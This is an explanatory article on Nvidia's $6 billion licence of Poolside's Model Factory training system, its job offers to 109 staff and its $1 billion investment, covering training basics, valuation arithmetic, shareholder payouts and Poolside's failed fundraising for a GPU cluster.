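# Nvidia's $6 billion licence and hiring deal with Poolside

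## Nvidia, Poolside and the terms needed to follow the deal

In August 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to license the software that Poolside, an American AI startup, uses to build its models. Nvidia also offered jobs to 109 of Poolside's staff and agreed to invest $1 billion in the remaining company. The terms come from a letter that Poolside's founders sent to their investors. The newsletter Newcomer reported the letter first, and TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* describes much of its contents. The founders wrote that the deal is "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire". An acquihire is a deal made mainly to hire a company's staff. When TNW published its article, Poolside had not released the letter and Nvidia had not commented.

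The licensed software, Model Factory, is Poolside's internal system for preparing data, training and testing models, and allocating chips among these jobs. Poolside has used it to build Laguna, a family of models for writing software.

### Poolside

Jason Warner and Eiso Kant founded Poolside in April 2023. Warner had been chief technology officer of GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is stored and shared, and Poolside (2024) credits him with incubating GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. Kant had tried the same idea before and failed. In a July 2026 interview, Latent Space's *Inside the Model Factory*, he said a 2015 essay on text-writing neural networks led him to switch his startup, source{d}, overnight to models that write code. The company had about 40 people working on the problem for four or five years and lost $12 million of its investors' money. He said that in hindsight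 they were on the right track and should have kept making the models bigger.

Poolside sells to organisations that are reluctant to let their code leave their own systems. In 2024 it was piloting a coding assistant with large enterprises and also targeting the public sector. By the summer of 2026, Poolside (2026) described its customers as government, defence and other highly regulated bodies, which can run its models on their own hardware. AI Engineer's *Poolside* (2026), a profile by the conference organiser, lists a desktop assistant, a platform that runs coding agents inside a customer's security boundary, and engineers who work directly with customers on installation.

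Poolside's headquarters is in San Francisco, but press accounts disagree about which country the company belongs to. Fortune (2024) called it "Paris-based". Three weeks later, Poolside said in a funding announcement that its headquarters was in the United States and that it had staff there and in Europe. Kant told Latent Space that the question of its nationality had troubled the company for years, and that Poolside was American "from day zero". The confusion arose because the founders expected a bidding war for researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area and so at first hired none there. They recruited remotely, from Seattle to Serbia to Singapore, and opened offices in Paris and London.

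The founders' titles have changed too, which explains why reports differ. Citi's *Investing in poolside* lists Warner as chief executive and Kant as chief technology officer at the time of the 2024 funding round. *Company Overview and Main Products*, a page on Poolside's support site, still gives Kant the older title. But the July 2026 press release names both men as co-chief executives, as did AI Engineer a week after the deal. Reports also differ on the number of founders. TNW counts three who are staying. The third is Margarida Garcia, whom MIT Technology Review lists as "founding team member and VP of Operations", but Poolside's own announcements name only Warner and Kant as founders.

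Poolside was small for a company that trains large models from scratch. Kant said it had fewer than 70 researchers and another 35 engineers in July 2026. If that count is right, Nvidia's 109 offers would cover roughly the whole technical staff.

### Nvidia

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs the graphics processing units (GPUs) that most AI companies use to train and run their models. GPUs are chips that perform many multiplications at the same time. Poolside was a customer. It used its 2024 funding to bring 10,000 Nvidia GPUs online and trained its Laguna models on Nvidia's H200.

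Nvidia was also a shareholder in Poolside. It took part in the $500 million round that Poolside closed in October 2024, and a year later, according to TNW, it committed up to $1 billion more. In *Why Nvidia Keeps Backing Would-Be Competitors to OpenAI*, Palazzolo describes Nvidia as the investor behind most of the new research labs and cites Reflection AI, where Nvidia supplied $800 million of a $2 billion round. The Information reported that in August 2026 Nvidia also lined up half a dozen financial firms, including Blackstone and Goldman Sachs, to finance $500 billion of AI infrastructure purchases.

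The commercial logic is that a lab with money spends much of it on chips. In *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting for Chinese readers, 杨 writes that Nvidia regards the spread of AI through the wider economy as central to securing future demand for its chips and computing systems, and that it wants to keep AI products from being concentrated in a few large companies. In a post defending its part in financing data centres, Nvidia names "frontier AI labs, AI clouds, enterprises and nations" as the customers for the computing power those centres supply.

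Nvidia also makes its own models, the Nemotron family, so it competed with the startup it had funded. In a July 2026 press release, Poolside said its newest model, Laguna S 2.1, had scored 70.2% on a test of command-line tasks, while Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model more than four times its size, had scored 56.4%. A month later, Nvidia agreed to license the system Poolside had used to produce Laguna S 2.1.

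### How a company makes a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Making a model means finding good values for them. Poolside described its procedure at length in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which serves as the example here.

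To build a model, Poolside first gathers web pages, program code, mathematics, academic papers and books, removes duplicates and noise, and cuts everything into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It had about 27 trillion unique tokens for its first two Laguna models. The data mix for the smaller model, XS.2, was 30.6% raw code and 25.2% web pages. Another quarter was mainly synthetic material, such as existing code that another model had rewritten with explanations in ordinary language.

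Then comes pre-training, which is by far the longest stage by amount of text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might follow, out of a vocabulary of 100,352. The training software compares the prediction with the token that really came next and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. XS.2 took in 24 million tokens for each such adjustment, and more than 30 trillion in all, which works out at well over a million adjustments. (The total is larger than the pool because the model reads some of the text more than once.)

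After pre-training, a model can continue a document but is not much use as an assistant. Post-training makes it more useful as one. Poolside first trains the model further on worked examples, which include conversations, reasoning, and records of an AI agent editing files and running commands. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and the training makes the behaviour that led to good scores more likely.

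Code suits this method because a computer can check it. Poolside takes a change that a programmer made to a public project, gives the model the project as it was before the change, and keeps the project's tests hidden. The model earns a reward if its attempt passes the tests. Poolside uses a task only if the programmer's original solution passes those tests and an empty answer fails them, because otherwise the model could earn a reward for doing nothing.

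The worked examples for the first Laguna models came to about 180 billion tokens, counting repeats, equal to less than 1% of the pre-training text, but their effect is disproportionately large. Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) attributes most of the difference between that model and its smaller predecessors to post-training.

Throughout this process, developers evaluate each version of a model by giving it a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and counting how many it completes. The scores need some care because companies often test their own models. Results also depend on the harness, the surrounding program that lets a model open files and run commands. Poolside tested Laguna S 2.1 in its own harness, and it concedes that this makes the model's score on one coding benchmark less comparable with rivals' scores, most of which came from a different harness.

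### Why training takes so many chips

Laguna M.1, the larger of the first two models, is a mixture-of-experts model with 225.8 billion parameters, but it uses only 23.4 billion of them for any given token. Most of the parameters in such a model sit in separate blocks called "experts", and a small routing function picks a few of these for each token. XS.2, for example, has 256 experts in a layer and sends each token to eight of them, plus one that handles every token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, and the number active for each token determines most of the arithmetic. Developers often write the two numbers together, so 118B-A8B, the label for Laguna S 2.1, means 118 billion parameters in total and 8 billion active.

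With those two numbers one can make a rough estimate of what training M.1 involved. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 23.4 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations

An H200 can in theory perform just under 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 40% of that would be a respectable rate in practice. At that rate, one chip would need more than 300 years. Poolside used 6,144, which cuts the time to about three weeks, or somewhat longer allowing for breakdowns and restarts.

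Memory is the other constraint. Poolside keeps a master copy of the parameters at four bytes each, which takes about 900 gigabytes for M.1. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so the model has to be spread over several chips before training can start. The chips must combine their results at every one of those million-odd adjustments, which requires very fast connections between them, so 6,144 chips scattered among rented data centres would not do the same job as the same number in one cluster.

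The final training run is only part of a lab's demand for computing power. Kant told Latent Space that Poolside runs 10,000 to 20,000 experiments a month, most of them far smaller than the final run, to decide what should go into the next model. A lab that wants to keep up with larger rivals has to keep finding larger clusters, and Poolside's failure to pay for one is a major reason it made the deal.

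### The vocabulary of the deal

Laguna S 2.1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone may download its trained parameters and run them, in this case from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The developer of an open-weight model may still keep the training data and the code that produced it private. Kant said in the interview that having the weights lets people modify a model but not recreate the work behind it. Nvidia did not need to pay $6 billion for Laguna S 2.1, which it could have downloaded, but it could not download the Model Factory.

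Nvidia has a non-exclusive licence to the Model Factory. This gives it permission to use the system, but Poolside still owns it, can keep using it and could license it to others, including Nvidia's competitors. An exclusive licence would prevent Poolside from licensing the system to anyone else, and some exclusive licences also prevent the owner from using what it has licensed.

The word acquihire combines "acquire" and "hire". Typically, a large company buys a startup of a dozen engineers, shuts down its product and puts the engineers to work on something else. In the Poolside deal, Nvidia is not buying the company, and $6 billion of the money is nominally for technology. Critics use the term "reverse acquihiring" when a buyer licenses a company's technology and hires its people without buying the company itself. Senator Warren's office (2026) applied the term to an earlier Nvidia deal and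 defined it as acquiring control of a company's key assets without acquiring the company. "Licence-and-hire deal" is a neutral term for the same arrangement.

There is a practical reason to combine the licence with the hiring. Kant said the Model Factory has grown from a handful of components to thousands, and he compared it to the electronics manufacturer Foxconn. He said someone who had been there from the early days and seen every decision could build it again, but a visitor walking in today would have no chance. If he is right, the software would be worth much less to Nvidia without some of the people who wrote it. Kant is a founder praising his own team, and he made the comparison a month before the deal became public, but it is plausible for any large body of code that a small group has written for its own use.

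The last term, pre-money valuation, applies to the $1 billion investment. It is the value the investor and company agree on for the business just before the new cash goes in. Adding the cash gives the post-money valuation. Nvidia is investing at $12 billion pre-money, so Poolside is worth $13 billion afterwards on paper. If the whole sum buys new shares, Nvidia gets one thirteenth of the company, or about 7.7%, on top of what it already held. Confusing the two valuations can distort comparisons between rounds. Poolside confirmed its 2024 valuation of $3 billion to the European startup publication Sifted, whose article *'We have to build a very strong revenue engine'* (2024) gives the figure as post-money. That round brought in $500 million of new cash, so the pre-money valuation was $2.5 billion, which is the figure to compare with the $12 billion of 2026.

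## What was agreed in August 2026 and who gets the money

### The letter and the reports that followed it

Nearly everything known about the terms comes from the founders' letter, which Newcomer described in a paywalled post on Thursday 20 August 2026. Other outlets followed within two days, but not all of them had independent information. The Information cited Newcomer's post, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software*, so its article is not independent confirmation, although Forkast writes that both it and Bloomberg confirmed the story. Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal provide better evidence. Bloomberg relied on people familiar with the matter, 杨 writes, and the Journal's reporters reviewed the letter themselves, according to Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy*.

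The letter's figures are probably reliable, because the founders were writing to people who expect a payment, and misstating its size or date could lead to a lawsuit. Their description of the type of deal may be less reliable, because founders have reasons to avoid both "acquihire", which usually suggests that a startup failed, and "acquisition", which suggests merger review.

### What Nvidia has confirmed

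Nvidia confirmed nothing about the deal in the first days, and neither company immediately replied to PYMNTS. In December 2025, by contrast, an Nvidia spokesperson told PYMNTS "We haven't acquired Groq" and described the company's licence and hiring deal with that chip startup.

Six days after Newcomer's post, Nvidia (2026) filed its quarterly report for the three months to 26 July. Poolside does not appear in the accounts, their notes or the management discussion. The quarter ended before the deal, but that cannot fully explain the omission, because the same report covers other business from August. It describes guarantees of up to $105 billion for a data centre campus in Ohio and the preliminary agreements behind Nvidia's $500 billion financing plan.

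The deal's size is a likelier reason. Nvidia's revenue that quarter was $96.2 billion, so $6 billion is less than six days of sales. The $1 billion investment would be even harder to spot, because Nvidia reports its commitments to invest in AI model makers and other private companies as a single total, which was $25 billion in July.

Nvidia reported operating expenses of $9.2 billion for the quarter to 25 October, up from $8.4 billion the quarter before, so it cannot have charged the whole $6 billion to operating expenses in that quarter. Either the licence had not yet taken effect, or Nvidia recorded it as an asset, which would spread the cost over later years. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's results filing, lists an agreement to buy the model-sharing site Hugging Face but does not mention Poolside. The omission is weak evidence,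 because a short list of highlights in November could easily leave out a deal from August.

It is uncertain whether the deal has closed. According to 杨's account of the Bloomberg report, Poolside's shareholders would be paid once the deal closed, which implies that it was still pending in August. About a week after the news, Gear Live wrote that Nvidia had "paid" the $6 billion, but this may just mean that it had agreed to pay.

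### The licence

Little is public about the licence except its fee and that it is non-exclusive, and reports differ on what it covers. 杨, following Bloomberg, describes the $6 billion as a fee for Poolside's AI models, while TNW and PYMNTS, following the letter, say it is for the software that produces them. The letter's version makes more sense, since anyone could already download the latest Laguna model.

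The published accounts omit several terms that could greatly change the licence's value: how long it lasts, whether Nvidia receives the source code, whether the training data is included, whether Nvidia may modify the system, and whether it may pass the system on to its own customers. A permanent licence to the source code, with the right to change it, would be almost as useful to Nvidia as owning the Model Factory. The main difference is that Nvidia could not stop Poolside from selling the same system to a competitor.

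Poolside can license the Model Factory again, but Nvidia's hiring makes that right harder to use, and it may not be worth much. A second buyer would receive thousands of software components when most of the people who understand them had offers from Nvidia.

It is also unclear how the two companies arrived at $6 billion. Nvidia has not explained its reason for paying such a large fee, which Amir Efrati of The Information wrote was unclear, according to TNW. The fee is small relative to Nvidia's revenue, but it equals about 11 weeks of the company's research and development spending, which was $7.1 billion in the quarter to July.

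### The 109 job offers

Several outlets reported the 109 job offers as hires. Forkast describes 109 people as "transferring", and Autobound (2026), which produces short company summaries for salespeople, states that Nvidia hired them. None of these reports gives the number who accepted, so 109 is best read as the most who could move under the deal as described.

Most of the Poolside employees offered jobs at Nvidia probably had good reasons to accept. They build large models, and Poolside's founders had just told shareholders that the company could not obtain enough chips to keep building frontier models. But people with this experience can also find work at other labs. Buyers sometimes make part of the price depend on how many employees join, or on whether certain named people do. Whether Nvidia did so here is not public.

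The offers cover almost everyone who worked on the models. In his July interview with Latent Space, Kant said the effort had involved "less than 115" researchers and engineers, a definition he called very broad because it included him. That means at most 113 people other than Kant. If all 109 offers went to people in that group, no more than four of them did not get one.

The match is less exact than the arithmetic suggests. Kant's narrower figures from the same interview add up to only about 105. Poolside was recruiting for all kinds of research and engineering jobs, so some of the 109 may have arrived after he spoke. A few offers may also have gone to staff outside both counts. Still, only a large change in a single month would alter the conclusion that Nvidia wanted nearly the whole technical team. The figures cover only technical staff, so they do not show what share of Poolside's total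 workforce would leave.

The new employees are to work on Nemotron, according to Financial News' *NVIDIA Bets 10 Trillion Won on Open AI Push* (2026), which relays the Journal's report. The article describes the $6 billion as payment for both the licence and the engineers, while other accounts describe it as payment for the licence alone. No published document divides the sum between the two.

Dividing the fee by the number of offers gives

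$6 billion ÷ 109 ≈ $55 million per person.

This calculation shows what Nvidia would be paying for each engineer if the software were worthless and everyone accepted. The more the software is worth, the less Nvidia is effectively paying for each hire. The figure doesn't include the salary and shares Nvidia offers the 109, which would be additional.

### The $1 billion investment

By the calculation given earlier, Nvidia's $1 billion should buy it about 7.7% of Poolside. 杨 adds that the licence fee is separate from the investment and that the $12 billion pre-money valuation excludes it.

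If the $12 billion valuation had included $6 billion of cash going to shareholders, the remaining business would have been worth only $6 billion. Because it excludes the fee, Nvidia is valuing Poolside at $12 billion even though the company is about to lose nearly all the people who built its models. Poolside would still have its founders, its customers, ownership of the Model Factory and whatever the founders plan to do next.

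The $12 billion pre-money valuation may be a poor guide to what an independent investor would pay. Nvidia negotiated the share price together with a much larger licence, so a concession on one could make up for a concession on the other. Nvidia also gives up little by accepting a generous valuation. Its $1 billion buys about 7.7% of Poolside at $12 billion and would buy 14.3% at $6 billion, a difference of less than seven percentage points.

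The companies may have carried over the $12 billion valuation from an earlier funding attempt without valuing Poolside afresh. In October 2025 Poolside was trying to raise $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, and Nvidia planned to contribute at least $500 million, rising to $1 billion if Poolside found the rest, according to Dataconomy's summary of a Bloomberg report. Poolside did not raise the money in time to pay for the cluster it wanted. Ten months later, the new deal had the same valuation and the same maximum investment. However, Dataconomy does not specify whether the earlier $12 billion included the new cash, and it is unclear whether the $1 billion of 2026 replaces Nvidia's earlier commitment or adds to it.

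### Why reports give the deal different sizes

Reporters have described the same deal as worth $6 billion, $7 billion or $12 billion, depending on which terms they counted.

| Figure | What it measures | Who receives the cash |
|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | The licence fee | Poolside, which plans to pass it to investors |
| $1 billion | Nvidia's purchase of shares | Poolside, if the shares are new |
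| $7 billion | The fee and the investment together | Poolside, in two separate payments |
| $12 billion | The agreed value of Poolside before the investment | Nobody |
| $13 billion | The agreed value after the investment | Nobody |

The best figure for Nvidia's spending is $7 billion, excluding the new employees' pay. Financial News uses that total and rounds it to 10 trillion won in its headline. Autobound confuses the company's value with the deal's price when it calls the transaction "a deal valued at $12 billion", since Nvidia is not buying the whole company.

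### Where the $6 billion goes

Poolside intends to distribute the $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027, TNW reports, citing the letter. That would leave only Nvidia's $1 billion investment to fund Poolside's future work.

In the published extracts, the founders give a deadline for the payout but do not explain why it might take more than a year. Nvidia may be paying in stages, as it did with Groq, which it still owed $986 million in July 2026, seven months after that deal. Poolside might also hold money back until it knows its tax bill or until any conditions on the fee are met.

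Tax could take a substantial part of the $6 billion. A licence fee is normally income for the company that receives it, and the 21% US federal tax on company profits would come to $1.26 billion on the full amount, leaving $4.74 billion. State taxes would add to the bill. Poolside can reduce it with its current costs and with losses from earlier years, although US law generally lets past losses offset no more than 80% of a year's taxable income. Investors may therefore receive less than $6 billion in total, unless Poolside covers the tax with other money. Its losses are not public, so a closer estimate would be guesswork.

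The remaining money has to be divided among the shareholders, and some shares may receive more than others. Founders and employees of a startup usually hold common shares or options to buy them, while venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which carry extra rights. The most important is the liquidation preference, the right to get back a fixed amount, usually the original investment, before common shareholders receive anything from a sale or winding-up.

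The 2024 funding round shows how much the rules matter. Its investors paid $500 million for one sixth of the company, at a post-money valuation of $3 billion. For simplicity, this example assumes that their stake has not been diluted since, that Poolside distributes the full $6 billion, and that no other shareholders have a preference. None of these assumptions is known to be true.

If Poolside pays an ordinary dividend, with preferred shares treated as if they were common, these investors receive one sixth, or $1 billion, and keep their shares. If instead the payout counts as the proceeds of a sale, they can use their preference. Under the most common terms they must choose between taking back their $500 million and sharing equally with the common holders. They would choose to share, since that gives them $1 billion. But some preferred shares are "participating", which means that the holder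 gets the original investment back and then also shares in the rest:

$500 million + (1/6 × $5.5 billion) ≈ $1.42 billion.

The extra amount, about $420 million, comes out of what everyone else receives, including founders and employees. Poolside's share classes, preferences and the method it will use to distribute the money are not public.

Nvidia took part in the 2024 round, so it should get part of the fee back unless it has agreed otherwise. If the whole fee were distributed equally among shares, Nvidia would receive $60 million for each 1% of Poolside it held before the deal. Its new shares probably don't carry a right to the fee, because Nvidia bought them at a valuation that excludes it.

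### What the departing staff receive

The founders write in their letter that the $6 billion is a licence fee that will go to investors, and that the $1 billion is an investment in the company. According to 杨, Bloomberg also reported that the payout will go to existing shareholders. Autobound, summarising an article from the French site lefilia.fr, instead states that the employees joining Nvidia will share about $6 billion and that the founders will receive about $1 billion. These amounts match the licence fee and the investment, so somebody has probably assigned each sum to the wrong recipients.

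The claim is partly true, because employees can be shareholders. A researcher who owned 0.1% of Poolside would receive $6 million if the full fee were divided equally among all shares. The amount would depend on how many shares the researcher held, regardless of whether they moved to Nvidia. The founders would be paid on the same basis and could receive a considerable amount, since founders usually keep large stakes.

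Many employees probably hold options rather than shares, so they are less certain to be paid. An option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, but normally no right to a dividend. Employees earn options gradually, usually over about four years. When they leave, they generally lose the options they have not yet earned and have a limited period, often 90 days, to exercise the rest by buying the shares. Someone who moved to Nvidia in the autumn of 2026 could therefore lose any unexercised options long before a distribution in late 2027.

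Poolside could avoid that outcome by letting departing staff keep options they had not fully earned, giving them longer to buy their shares, or paying option holders a bonus equal to the dividend. Latent Space calls the deal a very comfortable "golden parachute for investors and employees", which suggests its writers expected staff to benefit, but they gave no figures or terms. Without those, there is no sound way to estimate what a typical employee will get.

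### Why it matters that the licence is non-exclusive

The wording of the licence can affect who gets paid first. The National Venture Capital Association, the trade body for American venture investors, publishes a model charter that many startups adapt. It lists "deemed liquidation events", which are transactions that count as a sale of the company even though the company continues to exist. They include a merger and the sale, lease, transfer or exclusive licence of all, or substantially all, of the company's assets. After such an event, preferred shareholders can claim their liquidation preferences, and if the company does not wind itself up, they can require it to use the proceeds to buy back their shares.

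Exclusive licences are on the list because they can amount to a sale. A startup whose only valuable asset is a drug patent could give one buyer the sole right to use it until it expires. The startup would still own the patent but could earn nothing from it beyond what that buyer pays. Without this clause, the founders could in effect sell the company without their investors having the right to be paid first.

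Nvidia's licence is non-exclusive, so Poolside can still earn money from the Model Factory. On an ordinary reading of the model charter, Poolside has therefore not disposed of its main asset, and the deal would not automatically trigger the preferred shareholders' sale rights. An investor who wanted those rights could argue that the licence and the loss of nearly the whole technical team must be considered together, and that together they leave Poolside with very little. The argument's weakness is that employees are not company assets and can resign whenever they like.

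Investors would probably have had a say in any case, because the model charter also requires the consent of preferred shareholders before a company pays most dividends or buys back shares. Since Poolside plans to distribute the fee, its investors do not need a forced sale to get their money out. The non-exclusive wording would matter mainly for how preferred and common holders split the money, and for whether any single group could have blocked the deal. This assumes that Poolside's charter resembles the model, and companies often negotiate changes.

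### Acquihire or "reverse execuhire"

The founders claim that the deal is neither an acquisition nor an acquihire. They can point out that they are staying and that Poolside still owns its technology. Poolside is also receiving $1 billion of new capital, whereas a typical acquihire leaves no company to invest in.

Latent Space calls the deal a "reverse execuhire". It uses "execuhire" for deals such as Google's with the coding startup Windsurf, in which a large company hires a startup's leaders and leaves most of the staff behind. At Poolside the leaders are staying and the staff have job offers, and Latent Space believes this is the first deal of that kind. Senator Warren's office used a similar-sounding but broader term, "reverse acquihiring", which would cover both Windsurf and Poolside because it does not depend on who leaves.

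Latent Space's term accurately describes the movement of people, but whether the founders' denial is fair depends on whether Nvidia spent its $6 billion mainly to get the staff or the software. The large licence does not prove that it mainly wanted the software. Nvidia could have tried to recruit the same engineers one by one, but Poolside could have sued over its trade secrets if they had then rebuilt its system from memory. A licence removes that risk, so Nvidia would value one even if it mainly wanted the people.

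Poolside's plan to hand the fee to its investors also makes the founders' description harder to accept. Companies do this after they have been sold, while a company that licenses its software and intends to carry on as before would ordinarily spend much of the income on its business. On the other hand, Nvidia made offers to 109 people and paid far more than startups usually fetch in deals for their staff alone, which suggests that it highly valued having a working system from the first day. On the public evidence, "acquihire" describes what happens to Poolside's technical team quite well, but it poorly describes a deal that leaves the founders running a company with $1 billion in new funding.

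## Why Poolside agreed and what remains of it

Poolside had spent the previous winter trying and failing to raise $2 billion for computing power. In the investor letter, the founders say this is why they stopped building frontier models, meaning models that can match the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### From $500 million to $2 billion

In October 2024 Bain Capital Ventures led a $500 million round that valued Poolside at about $3 billion, according to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Partners with Poolside AI* (2025). A year later the founders wanted to raise $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, with up to half of the money coming from Nvidia.

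Reports of the second round put Poolside's valuation at either $12 billion or $14 billion. TBPN Digest's *Poolside AI is raising $2B at a $14B valuation* (2025) gives the higher figure, which probably includes the new $2 billion. If so, the $12 billion was a pre-money valuation, like the one Nvidia accepted in August 2026.

They also disagree about whether Nvidia had promised anything. TNW writes that Nvidia had "committed" up to $1 billion. But in April 2026 the Financial Times' *Poolside hunts data centre partners after CoreWeave deal falls through*, citing four people familiar with the matter, described only discussions, which had stalled along with the rest of the round. That version is better sourced and fits what happened afterwards. Nvidia's $1 billion in the August deal is therefore probably the money it had been discussing since 2025, rather than a second billion.

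### A power plant, a campus and 40,000 chips

Poolside wanted to own the site where it trained its models. In October 2025, Warner and Kant's *Announcing Project Horizon* presented a plan for a 2-gigawatt AI campus on 568 acres of the Longfellow Ranch in West Texas. Two gigawatts is roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Poolside would build the campus in eight phases of 250 megawatts and power it with its own gas turbines, next to one of the most productive gas fields in the United States.

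Its partner was CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power. CoreWeave agreed to supply Poolside with a cluster of more than 40,000 GPUs in Nvidia's GB300 systems, starting in December 2025. It also agreed to lease the first phase of Horizon for 15 years, with an option on another 500 megawatts.

TBPN Digest's *Poolside's Eiso Kant on securing 40,000 GB300s from CoreWeave* (2025) summarises an interview in which Kant explained why a company with about a hundred engineers would build a power plant. He thought AI companies lacked finished buildings with power connected more than they lacked chips or energy. A year earlier, a company could secure 50 megawatts within six to nine months. By October 2025, 250 megawatts required a 15-year lease worth billions of dollars and a wait of 18 to 24 months, which only the largest cloud companies could accept. If Poolside owned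 the campus, it could decide how much capacity to keep for its own training and how much to release to the market. It planned to truck in prefabricated two-megawatt halls, each with room for about 1,000 GPUs, and switch them on one at a time.

In CoreWeave's press release (2025), Kant said a lab had to be "vertically integrated from dirt to intelligence" to compete at the frontier. He also described the GB300 cluster as secured, although Poolside had not yet raised the money to pay for it.

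### How Poolside lost the cluster

According to the letter, Poolside had six weeks at the end of 2025 to raise $2 billion for the 40,000-GPU cluster, which was due in January. It did not close the round in time and lost the cluster.

The $2 billion works out to $50,000 for each of the 40,000 GPUs. It is unclear from the published extracts whether this would have bought the chips or rented them for some years. Renting seems more likely, since CoreWeave had agreed to provide the cluster, and a cloud company may want much of the rent before it switches anything on. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* describes one-year rentals for which cloud companies sometimes ask for the whole contract value in advance. Poolside's contract may have been longer and its terms easier, but a startup that did not yet have the money was a risky customer when other companies wanted the same chips.

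The Financial Times gives a slightly different account. Five people told it that Poolside could not get the first chips running by CoreWeave's deadline and that the two companies then ended their contract. CoreWeave said they had chosen different paths for their own "strategic and timing reasons". The chips were almost certainly not meant for the Texas campus, although the newspaper implies they were. The cluster was due in January, and satellite images from March 2026 still showed machines levelling the ground at the campus, according to Hoodline's *Remote West Texas AI Fortress Swears It Won’t Drain Fort Stockton Dry* (2026). The accounts are compatible if Poolside lacked the money to take delivery of a cluster elsewhere and the Texas lease collapsed with the rest of the partnership.

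The letter emphasises the six-week deadline but leaves out why investors hesitated. According to the Financial Times, Poolside struggled to convince them that it could train models as sophisticated as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They had little evidence to judge by, because Poolside had not released a model in almost three years of work. If investors had merely been slow, the round could have closed in February or March, but it was still stalled in April. The loss of the cluster may explain that later delay, since investors no longer had a clear use of the money to support. It does not explain why Poolside could not raise the other half earlier, when it had Nvidia's conditional backing.

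Poolside looked for other financing. It had already split in two in January 2026, with one company for models and another, Poolside Infrastructure Company, for the Texas project, so that each could appeal to different investors. It talked to Google about backing 400 megawatts at Horizon, but a person familiar with Google's position told the Financial Times that those talks were no longer active. The founders also hoped that releasing a model by the end of April would revive the talks with Nvidia and venture capital firms.

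At that point they were still betting that second-tier models could make money. They saw an opening especially in defence, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military use of its AI. Four months later they accepted a deal in which Nvidia offered jobs to nearly all their model builders.

### Would a bigger cluster have been enough?

The founders write in the letter that Poolside would produce a model that could rival the current frontier if it had 10,000 to 20,000 GB300s. But they say next year's frontier models will require a cluster "far more than an order of magnitude" larger, and that money alone will not secure one because data centre space and chips are also scarce. They expect the need for larger clusters to become even clearer as AI systems do more of the work of improving AI.

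A lab can train the same model on fewer chips, but more slowly. A three-week run would take 30 weeks on a cluster a tenth the size, and by then competitors could have released newer models.

The table below compares several clusters on one scale. It assumes that a GB300 or GB200 chip performs about two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100 or H200 at the same precision. These conversions are rough and ignore differences in memory and networking.

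| Cluster | Chips | Approximate equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Used to train Laguna M.1 | 6,144 H200s | 6,000 |
| Enough to rival the current frontier, according to the founders | 10,000–20,000 GB300s | 25,000–50,000 |
| The cluster Poolside lost | 40,000 GB300s | 100,000 |
| xAI's Colossus 1 | about 200,000 H100s and H200s, plus 30,000 GB200s | 275,000 |
| A one-gigawatt site | about 500,000 GB300s | 1,250,000 |

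The Colossus 1 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, which calls Colossus 1 the largest single cluster then in full operation, excluding Google's. The last row uses Poolside's planning figure of 1,000 GPUs for every two megawatts.

The founders' claim about next year looks sound. SemiAnalysis describes gigawatt-scale clusters under construction for OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and one such site would hold 25 to 50 times as many GB300s as the founders say they need today. Even the cluster Poolside lost would have been less than a tenth the size of one of these sites. If the $2 billion had arrived in time, it might have kept Poolside competitive for a year and given it a better chance of raising the next, much larger sum.

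It is harder to believe that 10,000 to 20,000 chips would have been enough to reach the current frontier. Colossus 1 had five to eleven times as much computing power and was already running when those gigawatt sites were still under construction. The comparison is a little unfair to Poolside, because a large lab also uses its chips for experiments and for serving customers. The Laguna models were also good for their size, which suggests that Poolside used its few chips well. But good results from about 6,000 H200s do not prove that the same team could match the leading labs with four to eight times as much computing power. Investors had doubted that it could, and Poolside will not be able to test this if most of the team moves to Nvidia.

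The costs point the same way. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information's *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, a sponsored article. At two kilowatts per GPU, that comes to as much as $100,000 for each chip with its share of the building and power supply:

- 20,000 GPUs would cost up to $2 billion.
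- 200,000 GPUs would cost up to $20 billion.
- A gigawatt site with 500,000 GPUs would cost up to $50 billion.

Renting spreads these costs over several years, but someone still has to trust the tenant to keep paying.

Nvidia is paying $7 billion in all, which at Huang's price would buy about 70,000 GPUs, several times the number the founders say they need to match today's best models. Yet Poolside plans to give $6 billion of it to its investors. The founders would presumably answer that matching today's best models would help little if those models will be out of date by the time a new cluster is running. Nvidia's proposal also included job offers to the engineers, so Poolside may never have had the option of taking the money and keeping the team.

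### The objection that Nvidia finances its own customers

When the $2 billion round became public in 2025, some observers objected that Nvidia would be paying for its own sales. DebtDeflation, an anonymous commenter on the forum Hacker News, noted that Poolside planned to spend much of Nvidia's $1 billion on GB300s and called it "one circular flow". Nvidia would have invested in Poolside, Poolside would have paid CoreWeave for the cluster, and CoreWeave would have paid Nvidia for chips.

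The concern is serious, though an anonymous comment carries little authority. Investors use Nvidia's sales to judge how much other companies want its chips, and sales are less informative if Nvidia supplied some of the cash. The arrangement also concentrates risk, because if the startup fails, Nvidia loses a customer and an investment at the same time.

According to 杨, Nvidia is open about the link between its investments and future chip sales, and defends helping to finance data centres by pointing to the customers who use them. On this view, the demand is real and Nvidia only helps customers pay for what they would want anyway.

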